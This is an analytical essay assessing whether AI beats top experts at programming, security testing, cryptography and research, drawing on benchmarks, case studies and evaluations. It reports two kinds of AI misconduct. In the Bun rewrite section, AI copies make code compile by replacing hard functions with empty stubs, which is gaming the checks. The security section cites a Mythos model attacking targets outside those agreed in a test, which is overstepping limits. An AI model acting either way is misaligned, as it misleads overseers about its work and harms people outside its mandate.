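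One target was gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, though the best versions failed one test out of 2,001, so they don't count as solutions under the strict rule. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. If so, Opus was 6 to 49 times as fast, counting 40-hour weeks. The range is wide because the engineer's time is an estimate.

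When the benchmark came out, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The models may have seen the original code in training, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains much, because AI rebuilt several programs that it showed no sign of having memorized and failed on some that it had memorized. A bigger limitation in comparing AI with a working programmer is that the AI can use the old program to settle any question about what the new one should do, while clients can rarely answer every such question.

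### The Bun rewrite

Bun is a program for running JavaScript code outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. It suffered from crashes and memory leaks that the programming language Rust largely prevents. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) described using an early version of Claude Fable 5 to move all 535,496 lines from another language, Zig, to Rust. The rewrite took 11 days in May 2026 and about $165,000 worth of AI use at list prices. He thinks three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year.

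Sumner did a lot of work himself. He spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns, tried the method on three of the 1,448 files, and then supervised the process for most of the 11 days. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude were running at once. Some wrote code, while others only looked for faults in it. Early on, the copies interfered with each other's files, and later some got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Each time, Sumner changed the instructions to stop it.

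Sumner merged the new version once it passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The new version fixed 128 bugs and ran 2 to 5% faster, but it introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all of which the team has fixed. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has a reason to present Claude favourably, but some outside evidence supports his statement that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, already runs on the Rust version. Willison (2026) searched his own installation of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that had not yet been fully released.

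If his estimate of a year is even roughly right, no human team could have matched Claude's speed. It's much less clear that Claude did the work better than excellent engineers would have. Nobody did it by hand, so we don't know how many regressions they would have introduced. Claude was also translating existing code, so the design was already settled, and the tests could detect errors. Much of the improvement in reliability comes from Rust itself, which was Sumner's choice rather than Claude's.

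### Finding bugs and proving that there are none

The copies of Claude that reviewed Bun's code caught many errors, but review can't show that no errors remain. Formal verification can rule out particular kinds of error, using a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. A computer checks the proof step by step. This suits AI well because nobody has to trust the author of a machine-checked proof.

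Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program unusual inputs to try to make it crash. Software converted each test into a precise statement that no input could cause a crash, which Claude then had to prove. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and drafted fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

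EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the proofs. They cover only 239 of the libraries' entry points and only inputs under 64 megabytes. They apply to code for RISC-V chips, which most laptops and phones don't use, and rely on a mathematical model of the chip and of Linux. They rule out only crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, so a library could pass and still produce wrong output, such as turning every photograph black.

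Anthropic compares this with the seL4 operating system kernel, which took people 20 person-years to verify. But the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger property than not crashing. No group of human experts has proved this much about this many libraries, so in sheer volume Claude is well beyond them. Whether it could beat the best of them to a proof as deep as seL4's is still an open question. (Finding flaws that an attacker could exploit is a separate skill, with its own contests between people and AI.)

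### Design and maintenance

AI does noticeably worse when the task calls for judgement about how code should be organized. The company Snorkel AI (2026) runs Senior SWE-bench, which scores whether a solution is "tasteful" as well as correct. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 34.7%. Each solved 33 tasks tastefully, which implies about 95 tasks in all. Together they solved 55 tastefully, or 58%, but someone would have to pick out the tasteful solutions, which is itself a senior engineer's job. On LibraryDesignBench, another Snorkel AI test, agents design libraries for other agents, and the best model passes 48.9% of the time.

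These leaderboards list only models. A senior engineer would presumably beat 35%, but she wouldn't get 100%, because engineers' tastes differ.

The most realistic test of maintenance is in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026). The company licensed private code from real businesses and asked agents to make changes to it, such as correcting a bill or a tax calculation. The agents had to discover each business's own rules and habits. Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, compared with its 92% on the Rails tasks. Each system attempted the same ten tasks eight times, so a different ten might have produced a quite different score. Still, the businesses' own engineers handle problems like these as part of their jobs, and I would be surprised if they failed at 60% of them. I therefore read the result, cautiously, as a sign that AI was still behind ordinary professionals at this work in September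 2026.

There is also evidence from companies that use AI every day. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools, using records of 300 million work events. Agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' output of software rose by less. Colleagues took longer to review the code, commented on it more and sent a larger share back for revision. If agents wrote better code than the people they were helping, one would expect fewer revisions. (Reviewers may also be stricter with code that they suspect came from AI.)

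Evidence is scarcest on how well AI can work out what users need. MirrorCode doesn't test this, because the agent only has to copy an existing program. In Bun's case, Sumner worked this out himself after years of dealing with users' crashes. A fair test would give a programmer and an AI the same chance to question a client who has a vague complaint.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

Anthropic stated in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to the news site Infobae. That was a year later than Dario Amodei had expected AI to be writing 90% of code. Anthropic also reported in the filing that the code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times its 2024 level.

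The share of code written by AI measures how much of the writing it does, not whether it is better than the best programmers. Trainees may write most of a law firm's first drafts without being its best lawyers, and Anthropic's engineers still direct and review much of what Claude writes. Cost and speed also affect how much work is given to AI.

The amount of code is a poor guide too. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined an earlier figure from Anthropic, that its contributors were merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In his simplest model, a researcher's total output rises by a factor of

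U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that went on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is √8, or about 2.8. Coding was only half the job, so eight times the code doesn't give eight times the research.

Even 2.8 may be too high, because AI may use more lines to do the same thing, and people now ask for code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, and some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. With the newer figure of 45, the same formula gives 6.7, so the estimate depends heavily on whether a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2024.

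Epoch AI analyzed the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Instead of counting lines, it asked three AI models to estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing fraction of days, a contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates. This is a better measure than lines of code, but it again relies on estimated human times.

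### Developers with and without AI

METR's first trial of how AI affects programming speed ran from February to June 2025. In it, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. The tasks took two hours on average. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task, and tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

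That result is out of date because it concerns models from early 2025. A second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, began in August 2025, and METR (2026) published the results the following February.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
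| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore tended to miss the work on which AI helped most, and METR calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up.

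METR has since tried other methods. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, though the first trial showed that such impressions can be very wrong. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone used AI and had eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design avoids the problem of developers who refuse to work without AI, but it can't show how either group would have compared with people who didn't use it.

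These trials compare people who have AI with people who have no AI or an older model, so they don't test AI alone against a programmer. They are still indirect evidence about Musk's forecast, because if AI could beat the best programmers at every task, a developer could hand over the task and do almost nothing. Developers plainly couldn't do that in early 2025.

### What a Stockfish-level result would look like

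A direct trial would recruit programmers with outstanding records, working alone or in teams, and give them and the AI the same specifications, tools and computing budget for running their programs. The programmers would work without AI. The projects should be new, so that the code could not be in any model's training data, and large enough to require substantial design work, perhaps two weeks of a programmer's time. Outsiders would write hidden tests for correctness, speed and security.

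Badly organized code can pass those tests and still be hard to change, so experienced maintainers would take over both programs without knowing who wrote which. The organizers would first have to standardize formatting and comments, or the maintainers might recognize AI code by its style. For six months the maintainers would add features and fix bugs, and the organizers would record how long each change took and what it broke. The maintainers would then say which program they would rather keep.

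A lead the size of Stockfish's means winning about 99% of comparisons. AI would have to win about 300 in a row to demonstrate a win rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, and an AI whose true rate was exactly 99% would do that only one time in twenty. Allowing a few losses would be more reasonable. If AI won 297 of 300 comparisons, the organizers could be 95% confident that its true win rate was above 97%, a lead of about 600 Elo points. The maintainers' preferences are too subjective for such a margin, so a clear majority would have to be enough for that measure.

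At two weeks per project, 300 comparisons would take about twelve years of top programmers' time, which a large AI company could easily afford. The six months of maintenance are a bigger problem because the forecast has a deadline. If the AI wrote its programs in December 2027, the maintainers would not give their verdict until mid-2028.

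## Does AI test computer security better than human experts?

Security testing is hacking with the owner's permission. A tester looks for flaws in a program or network, shows that an intruder could exploit them, judges how serious each one is, reports them to the owner and often helps fix them. Some testers work for the company that makes the software, and others for consultancies. Many also collect bug bounties, rewards that companies pay to outsiders who report flaws.

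Musk reportedly mentioned AI's skill at hacking when he made his forecast, and hacking is one of the fields where the forecast looks strongest. In April 2026, one AI model found about as many security flaws in the Firefox web browser as its developers usually fix in a year. It's less clear that AI beats the best human testers, because researchers have seldom tested both on the same targets, and hardly ever on targets that someone was defending.

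### AI and people on the same targets

The most direct comparison is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), in which ten professionals and several AI agents looked for security flaws in a live university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, finished second, behind one professional and ahead of the other nine. It found nine real flaws, and 82% of its reports were correct. One version cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional. However, the agents raised more false alarms than the professionals, and some well-known agents did worse than most of them. Ten people are also too few to include the best testers in the world.

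In the same year, an AI tester from the company XBOW reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a website that runs bug bounties. The ranking depends on volume as well as skill, so a program that can examine many websites at once has an advantage. XBOW's staff also reviewed the reports before submitting them.

Models have improved a great deal since then. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model only to selected organizations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first. Anthropic later expanded the programme to roughly 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One (2026).

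The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on tasks that require finding and exploiting weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Six of the tasks take a person at least eight hours, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even under a tight limit on how much text it could process, so the tasks were too easy to show how good the model was. AISI had only a few human timings for those six, so the figures in hours are rough.

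AISI's simulated company networks are harder. One requires 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, and in 3 of 10 on a second network that no model had completed before. The 20-hour estimate does not come from a trial, so there is no human success rate to compare with the model's.

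AI can probably do more in December 2026 than these results show. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

### Firefox and curl

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find security flaws. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes the March results. In April, Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 security bugs that Mythos Preview had found. It fixed 423 security bugs from all sources that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

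Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities Claude found as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Mozilla doesn't usually check whether an attacker could exploit such a bug, and in most cases an attacker would need several of them to take over the browser. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* suggested that many of the 271 were minor because the official list credited only three entries to Claude, but Mozilla explains that it groups the bugs it finds internally under a few shared entries.

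The rise from 22 to 271 was only partly due to the model. Mozilla had meanwhile built software that has a model test each suspected flaw and discards those it can't reproduce. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, including fixes. The Firefox results are therefore strong evidence about AI's ability to find flaws, but much weaker evidence about its ability to do the rest of a tester's job.

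According to SecurityWeek, Mozilla thinks an elite human researcher could have found every one of the 271 bugs. That describes how hard each bug was to find, not how many a researcher could find in a month. One of the bugs that AI found in Firefox had been there for 20 years, so people had plenty of time to find it. But the models failed to get past some of Firefox's defences. In earlier years, human researchers had escaped the browser's protections by one route, and Mozilla changed the design in response. It saw the models try that route many times without success.

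Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months, so the jump is probably real, though its size is uncertain. An index like this only compares models with each other, so it can't show how they compare with the best human experts.

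The evidence on finding flaws is more ambiguous. Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws found was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered Glasswing's members up to $100 million of free use, and they were searching much harder than before. With the same budget, older models might have found many of the same flaws.

The result for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, supports that suspicion. Its maintainers had already checked it with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was any better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that AI was already very good at finding flaws before Mythos, and that the practical gain may lie mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. (Curl may also have had few flaws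 left, in which case even a perfect tester would have found little.)

Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview may be about as good as an elite researcher at finding flaws. It is certainly faster. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in the Glasswing programme, reported that the newest models did the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks, or more than 17 times its usual speed. This is the company's estimate, not the result of a timed contest, but even if it is several times too high, no human team could keep up.

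### Cryptography

In cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments, AI can be compared with every expert who has published on a problem. Researchers publish the best attacks they find on each encryption method, so an AI that finds a better attack has gone further than all of those experts. This comes closer to the strict reading of Musk's forecast than a contest against ten professionals. The comparison still isn't fair, because experts may have spent little time on a particular method.

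The clearest advance over human work is an improved attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that is meant to withstand future quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. It reduces the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, by using a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had exploited before. The person supervising was not an expert in this type of cryptography and mostly gave practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. No production system uses HAWK, and its larger versions remain impractical to attack.

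Mythos Preview also sped up an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. Researchers had been refining that type of attack for years, but this improvement needed a new idea. The faster attack is still far from practical, and it doesn't work on the full cipher.

The records in factoring relied less on new mathematics. RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can work out which two prime numbers were multiplied to produce a given large number. The 829-bit record set in 2020 took a few months on tens of thousands of machines (Schneier, 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*). It stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of an 862-bit number (Scientific American, *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*). Sixteen days later, Weis (2026) published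 the factors of an 896-bit number in *RSA-896*, having found them with Claude.

According to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026), AI agents adapted existing software to run on graphics chips in both cases. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the second calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. A GPU-year is one graphics chip running for a year, so about 1,100 chips must have been running at once. Few people have that many spare chips and a reason to use them for factoring, which may be part of why the old record lasted six years. The agents saved people a lot of difficult programming, but keys of 2,048 bits remain out of reach. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, have also found cheaper attacks on the older 1,024-bit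 keys.

In November, Anthropic shared results on the mathematics behind some of the new standards meant to resist quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, treats the main result as a theoretical advance. As keys get longer, their security against a quantum computer would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. But at the key sizes in current standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best attacks people had already found, so those attacks remain the best in practice.

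The most important result may be one that outsiders can't yet assess. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company had independently discovered mathematical flaws in some of the methods that keep internet traffic secure while testing unreleased models. The companies see no immediate danger to the public, and they are not publishing their methods. Neither they nor the US government has revealed which standards are affected, or whether the flaws break or only weaken them, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research* (2026).

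Completely breaking a standard that experts had been attacking for decades would be better evidence of a model's superhuman ability than anything now public. Slightly weakening it would count for much less. The strength of the evidence also depends on how much of the work the human researchers did, which the statement doesn't specify.

### What is easy to score, and what isn't

A computer can often check whether a claimed security flaw is real. If a test crashes the program or recovers a secret key, nobody has to trust the tester or judge the quality of the report. Apart from *MirrorCode*, few tests of programming have such a clear result.

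Some claims in cryptography take longer to check. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) contrasts the attack on HAWK, which anyone can run, with the attack on AES, which is faster than earlier ones but still too slow to run. Mythos Preview developed the AES attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. Machine-checked proofs, like those Claude wrote for software libraries, can help, but experts still have to check that they prove the right statement.

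False alarms are hard to weigh against real finds. Suppose an AI sends in 100 reports and half are right, while a person sends in 20 and all are right. The AI has found 30 more flaws, but if each false report takes two hours to investigate, the owner has spent 100 hours on false alarms. Whether the extra 30 flaws justify that time depends on how dangerous they are.

Missed flaws are harder still to count, because nobody knows how many a program contains. A method biologists use to count fish in a lake gives a rough estimate. Suppose AI finds 60 flaws, people independently find 40, and 20 flaws are on both lists. The AI has found half of the flaws on the human list. If it has also found half of all the flaws, the program contains 120. The two lists together cover 80 different flaws, so 40 are on neither. The true number is probably higher, because AI and people both tend to find the easy flaws.

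The biggest gap in the evidence is how well AI performs against networks that people are defending. AISI acknowledges that its simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive software, and that the AI is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The AI also starts with access to the network, which a real intruder has to gain first. Professional testers often have to get in and stay unnoticed while a security team looks for them. They must also attack only the targets agreed with the client, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes a case in which a newer Mythos model did not.

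### A contest that could decide it by the end of 2027

Organizers could choose 20 large programs, with their owners' permission, and give an AI system and a human team two weeks to test each one. The human teams should include winners of major hacking contests and people with outstanding bug-bounty records. They could use ordinary testing software but no AI models, and the AI would work without human help. Judges who didn't know which side had sent a report would confirm each flaw, rate its severity and deduct points for false alarms. If the two sides were equally good, the AI would win 15 or more of the 20 only about 2% of the time, so 15 wins would be strong evidence that it was better at testing software.

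To show that it was better at security testing as a whole, AI would also have to beat the human teams at breaking into networks with skilled defenders, without attacking anything outside the agreed targets. A two-week contest could start in early December 2027 and still finish before Musk's deadline.

It would count heavily against Musk if the human teams won most of the 20 contests. Under the strict reading, he would also be wrong if the AI won on software but defenders regularly caught it in networks where the best human testers went unnoticed.

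## Does AI do research better than the best researchers?

Finding the attack on HAWK was mathematical research as much as hacking. But a researcher's whole job is to choose a question worth answering, find an idea that might answer it, carry out the work, check the result and explain it to others.

The strongest evidence for Musk's forecast comes from mathematics. In November 2026, AI helped settle the most famous problem in mathematics and one of the biggest in theoretical computer science. In September, Anthropic still rated Claude Fable 5.1 well below its own staff at AI research. There are few direct comparisons between AI and researchers in the laboratory sciences.

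### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a number t, roughly one number in ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so around a million it is about one in 14. Adding up these densities gives an estimate, li(x), of how many primes there are up to x. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that amounts to a limit on the error in this estimate. If N(x) is the true count, then for every x above 2,657

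|N(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π

There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is about 78,628. The error is 130, which is within the limit of about 550. Computers can check any number of such cases, but until this year nobody could prove that the limit always holds.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved both the Riemann hypothesis and a broader version of it. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). That is probably more Lean than people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

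Experts usually need months to check a major proof, but the organizations behind Lean and its main mathematical library endorsed the proof of the original Riemann hypothesis the next day (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). Mathematicians ran several checking programs in case one had a bug, and they confirmed that the code states the real Riemann hypothesis. So the theorem is secure, even though no human has read the whole argument.

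Alpöge's contribution is harder to determine. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. By that account, he planned to combine two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the real setting that matched it. The argument is based on an older proof of an easier relative of the hypothesis. That proof uses multiplicity (roughly, how many times over a function equals zero at a point), which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, so the new proof imitates it with a long chain of transformations. Claude proposed that for a sum of length X, the chain should have √X links, so a sum of length one million would need a thousand. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he counted tens of such moments. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

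His timeline runs for less than six weeks, from an OpenAI result announced on 6 October to the broader hypothesis on 16 November. Anthropic had reported in August that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had stumbled on a different new result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. By the second attempt, Claude had new mathematics to build on and Alpöge had found his direction, so we can't tell how much of the difference he made. Repeating the attempt without him would no longer settle the question, because the proof is public.

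If an expert's steering counts as part of the work, a mathematician and Claude achieved this together. But mathematicians without AI had failed for 167 years, and Alpöge doesn't suggest that he could have finished it by himself.

Nobody has explained the proof yet. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must give people insight, so this one hardly counts as a proof.

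That goes too far, because mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", and all of those conclusions are now established, whether or not anyone understands why. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that understanding is part of a mathematician's job. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, has argued that his profession should care less about who proves something first and more about digesting it, which includes finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof" (McBurnett quotes the lecture). Explaining a proof is also a digital task, so Musk's "anything" includes it.

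### VP ≠ VNP, and what is still open

On 23 November Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem dates from the late 1970s and concerns how many steps a calculation needs.

A grid of four numbers, with a and b in the top row and c and d below them, has determinant ad − bc and permanent ad + bc. The two formulas are nearly identical, and for a 20-by-20 grid each has about 2.4 × 10^18 terms. But a shortcut for the determinant takes only a few thousand multiplications, while the best general methods for the permanent take millions of steps, and the gap widens quickly as the grid grows. The new proofs show that no such shortcut exists for the permanent. For any method that uses only additions and multiplications, the number of steps eventually outgrows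 any fixed power of the grid's size.

Both proofs come with Lean versions. Lance Fortnow, who also works on the theory of computation, called the result the field's most important of the year, "for now". It looks less likely that AI needs Alpöge in particular to produce such proofs, because two companies' systems have now done so, though OpenAI's system may have benefited from Anthropic's work.

In other cases, people argue about the credit, which Lean can't settle because it can certify a proof but can't show where the idea came from. In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down by predicting infinite speeds. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken on the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using, and OpenAI denied this.

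P versus NP, the more famous relative of VP versus VNP, is still open. So are the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem, according to a November survey of the Millennium Prize problems by the Taiwanese outlet Yam News. Human mathematicians haven't solved these problems either, so AI's failure to solve them doesn't show that people are still ahead. That would take problems that people solve and AI can't.

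Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. No single expert covers all those areas, so the breadth of the results was more impressive than any one of them. The team had finished these trials by the end of 2025, and today's systems would presumably do better on the eight problems where AlphaEvolve fell short.

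### Record-breaking elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B, where A and B are rational numbers (whole numbers or fractions). Number theorists look for solutions in which x and y are also rational. A line through two of these solutions usually gives a third, so a few starting solutions can generate infinitely many. The rank of a curve is, roughly, how many independent starting solutions it takes to generate all the others. Most curves that people write down have a very small rank, and nobody knows whether there is a maximum rank.

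Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found an elliptic curve of rank at least 29 in 2024, the first new record in eighteen years. In 2026 Claude, working with Alpöge and Ava Howell, found one of rank at least 30, and the same team posted one of rank at least 31 on 23 August. Epoch AI had listed rank 30 as a challenge in *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, hoping that any AI solution would come "because of a useful new idea".

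That hope seems to have been disappointed. Quanta's November article on the contest, *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, puts the record at 32 but reports that the AI-assisted searches used a technique Elkies pioneered in 2006. This is like the factoring records, in which AI made an existing method run much faster. Three new records in a few months is more than people managed in the previous two decades, but Elkies still had the best idea about how to find such curves.

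### Research on AI itself

AI companies should know better than anyone how their models compare with researchers, because they work with both. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged the model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". It made this judgment in a risk assessment, where a company may prefer a low estimate, but it is still a striking statement about its own product.

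METR (2026) then examined a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It tested the model, sent Anthropic a questionnaire and interviewed a researcher there. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was less certain about this. METR took no payment. Anthropic could propose edits, but METR approved the final text.

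Much of the evidence for that step came from the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Another version compares models directly with people. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* had 18 models try to improve the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's numbers during training, in 153 runs without human help. None matched the human record. Claude Fable 5 came closest, closing 81.7% of the gap over almost nine days, and Claude Opus 5 came second with 53.6%. Newer models may well have beaten the record since.

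The speedrun supplies both the question and the score, and AI has done worse when it had to supply them itself. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task and found that it chose poorly how to measure success and which information mattered, though the same model solved some very hard software tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested. Epoch AI found similar weaknesses in November when it gave newer models research tasks from its own work. METR (2026) has since used an open-ended task called Sunlight, in which the model researches a topic and writes a report. Such tasks are probably closer to a researcher's job than the speedrun, but they are also much harder to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

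### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR has also studied AI's effect on a whole company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which compare the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

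| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

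METR says the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

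Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, Anthropic's public account doesn't seem inflated. In August the company said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's private indicators, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

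Even a precise figure of two would not mean that AI was better than Anthropic's researchers. If AI can do half of their work almost instantly, they can hand over that half and finish in about half the time, even if AI is worse than they are at all the rest.

In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work Claude led. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and they may misjudge who led it, for instance if an engineer made the key decision in a conversation that left no record. Like Claude's share of the company's code, the estimate also doesn't show whether Claude does the work better than a person would.

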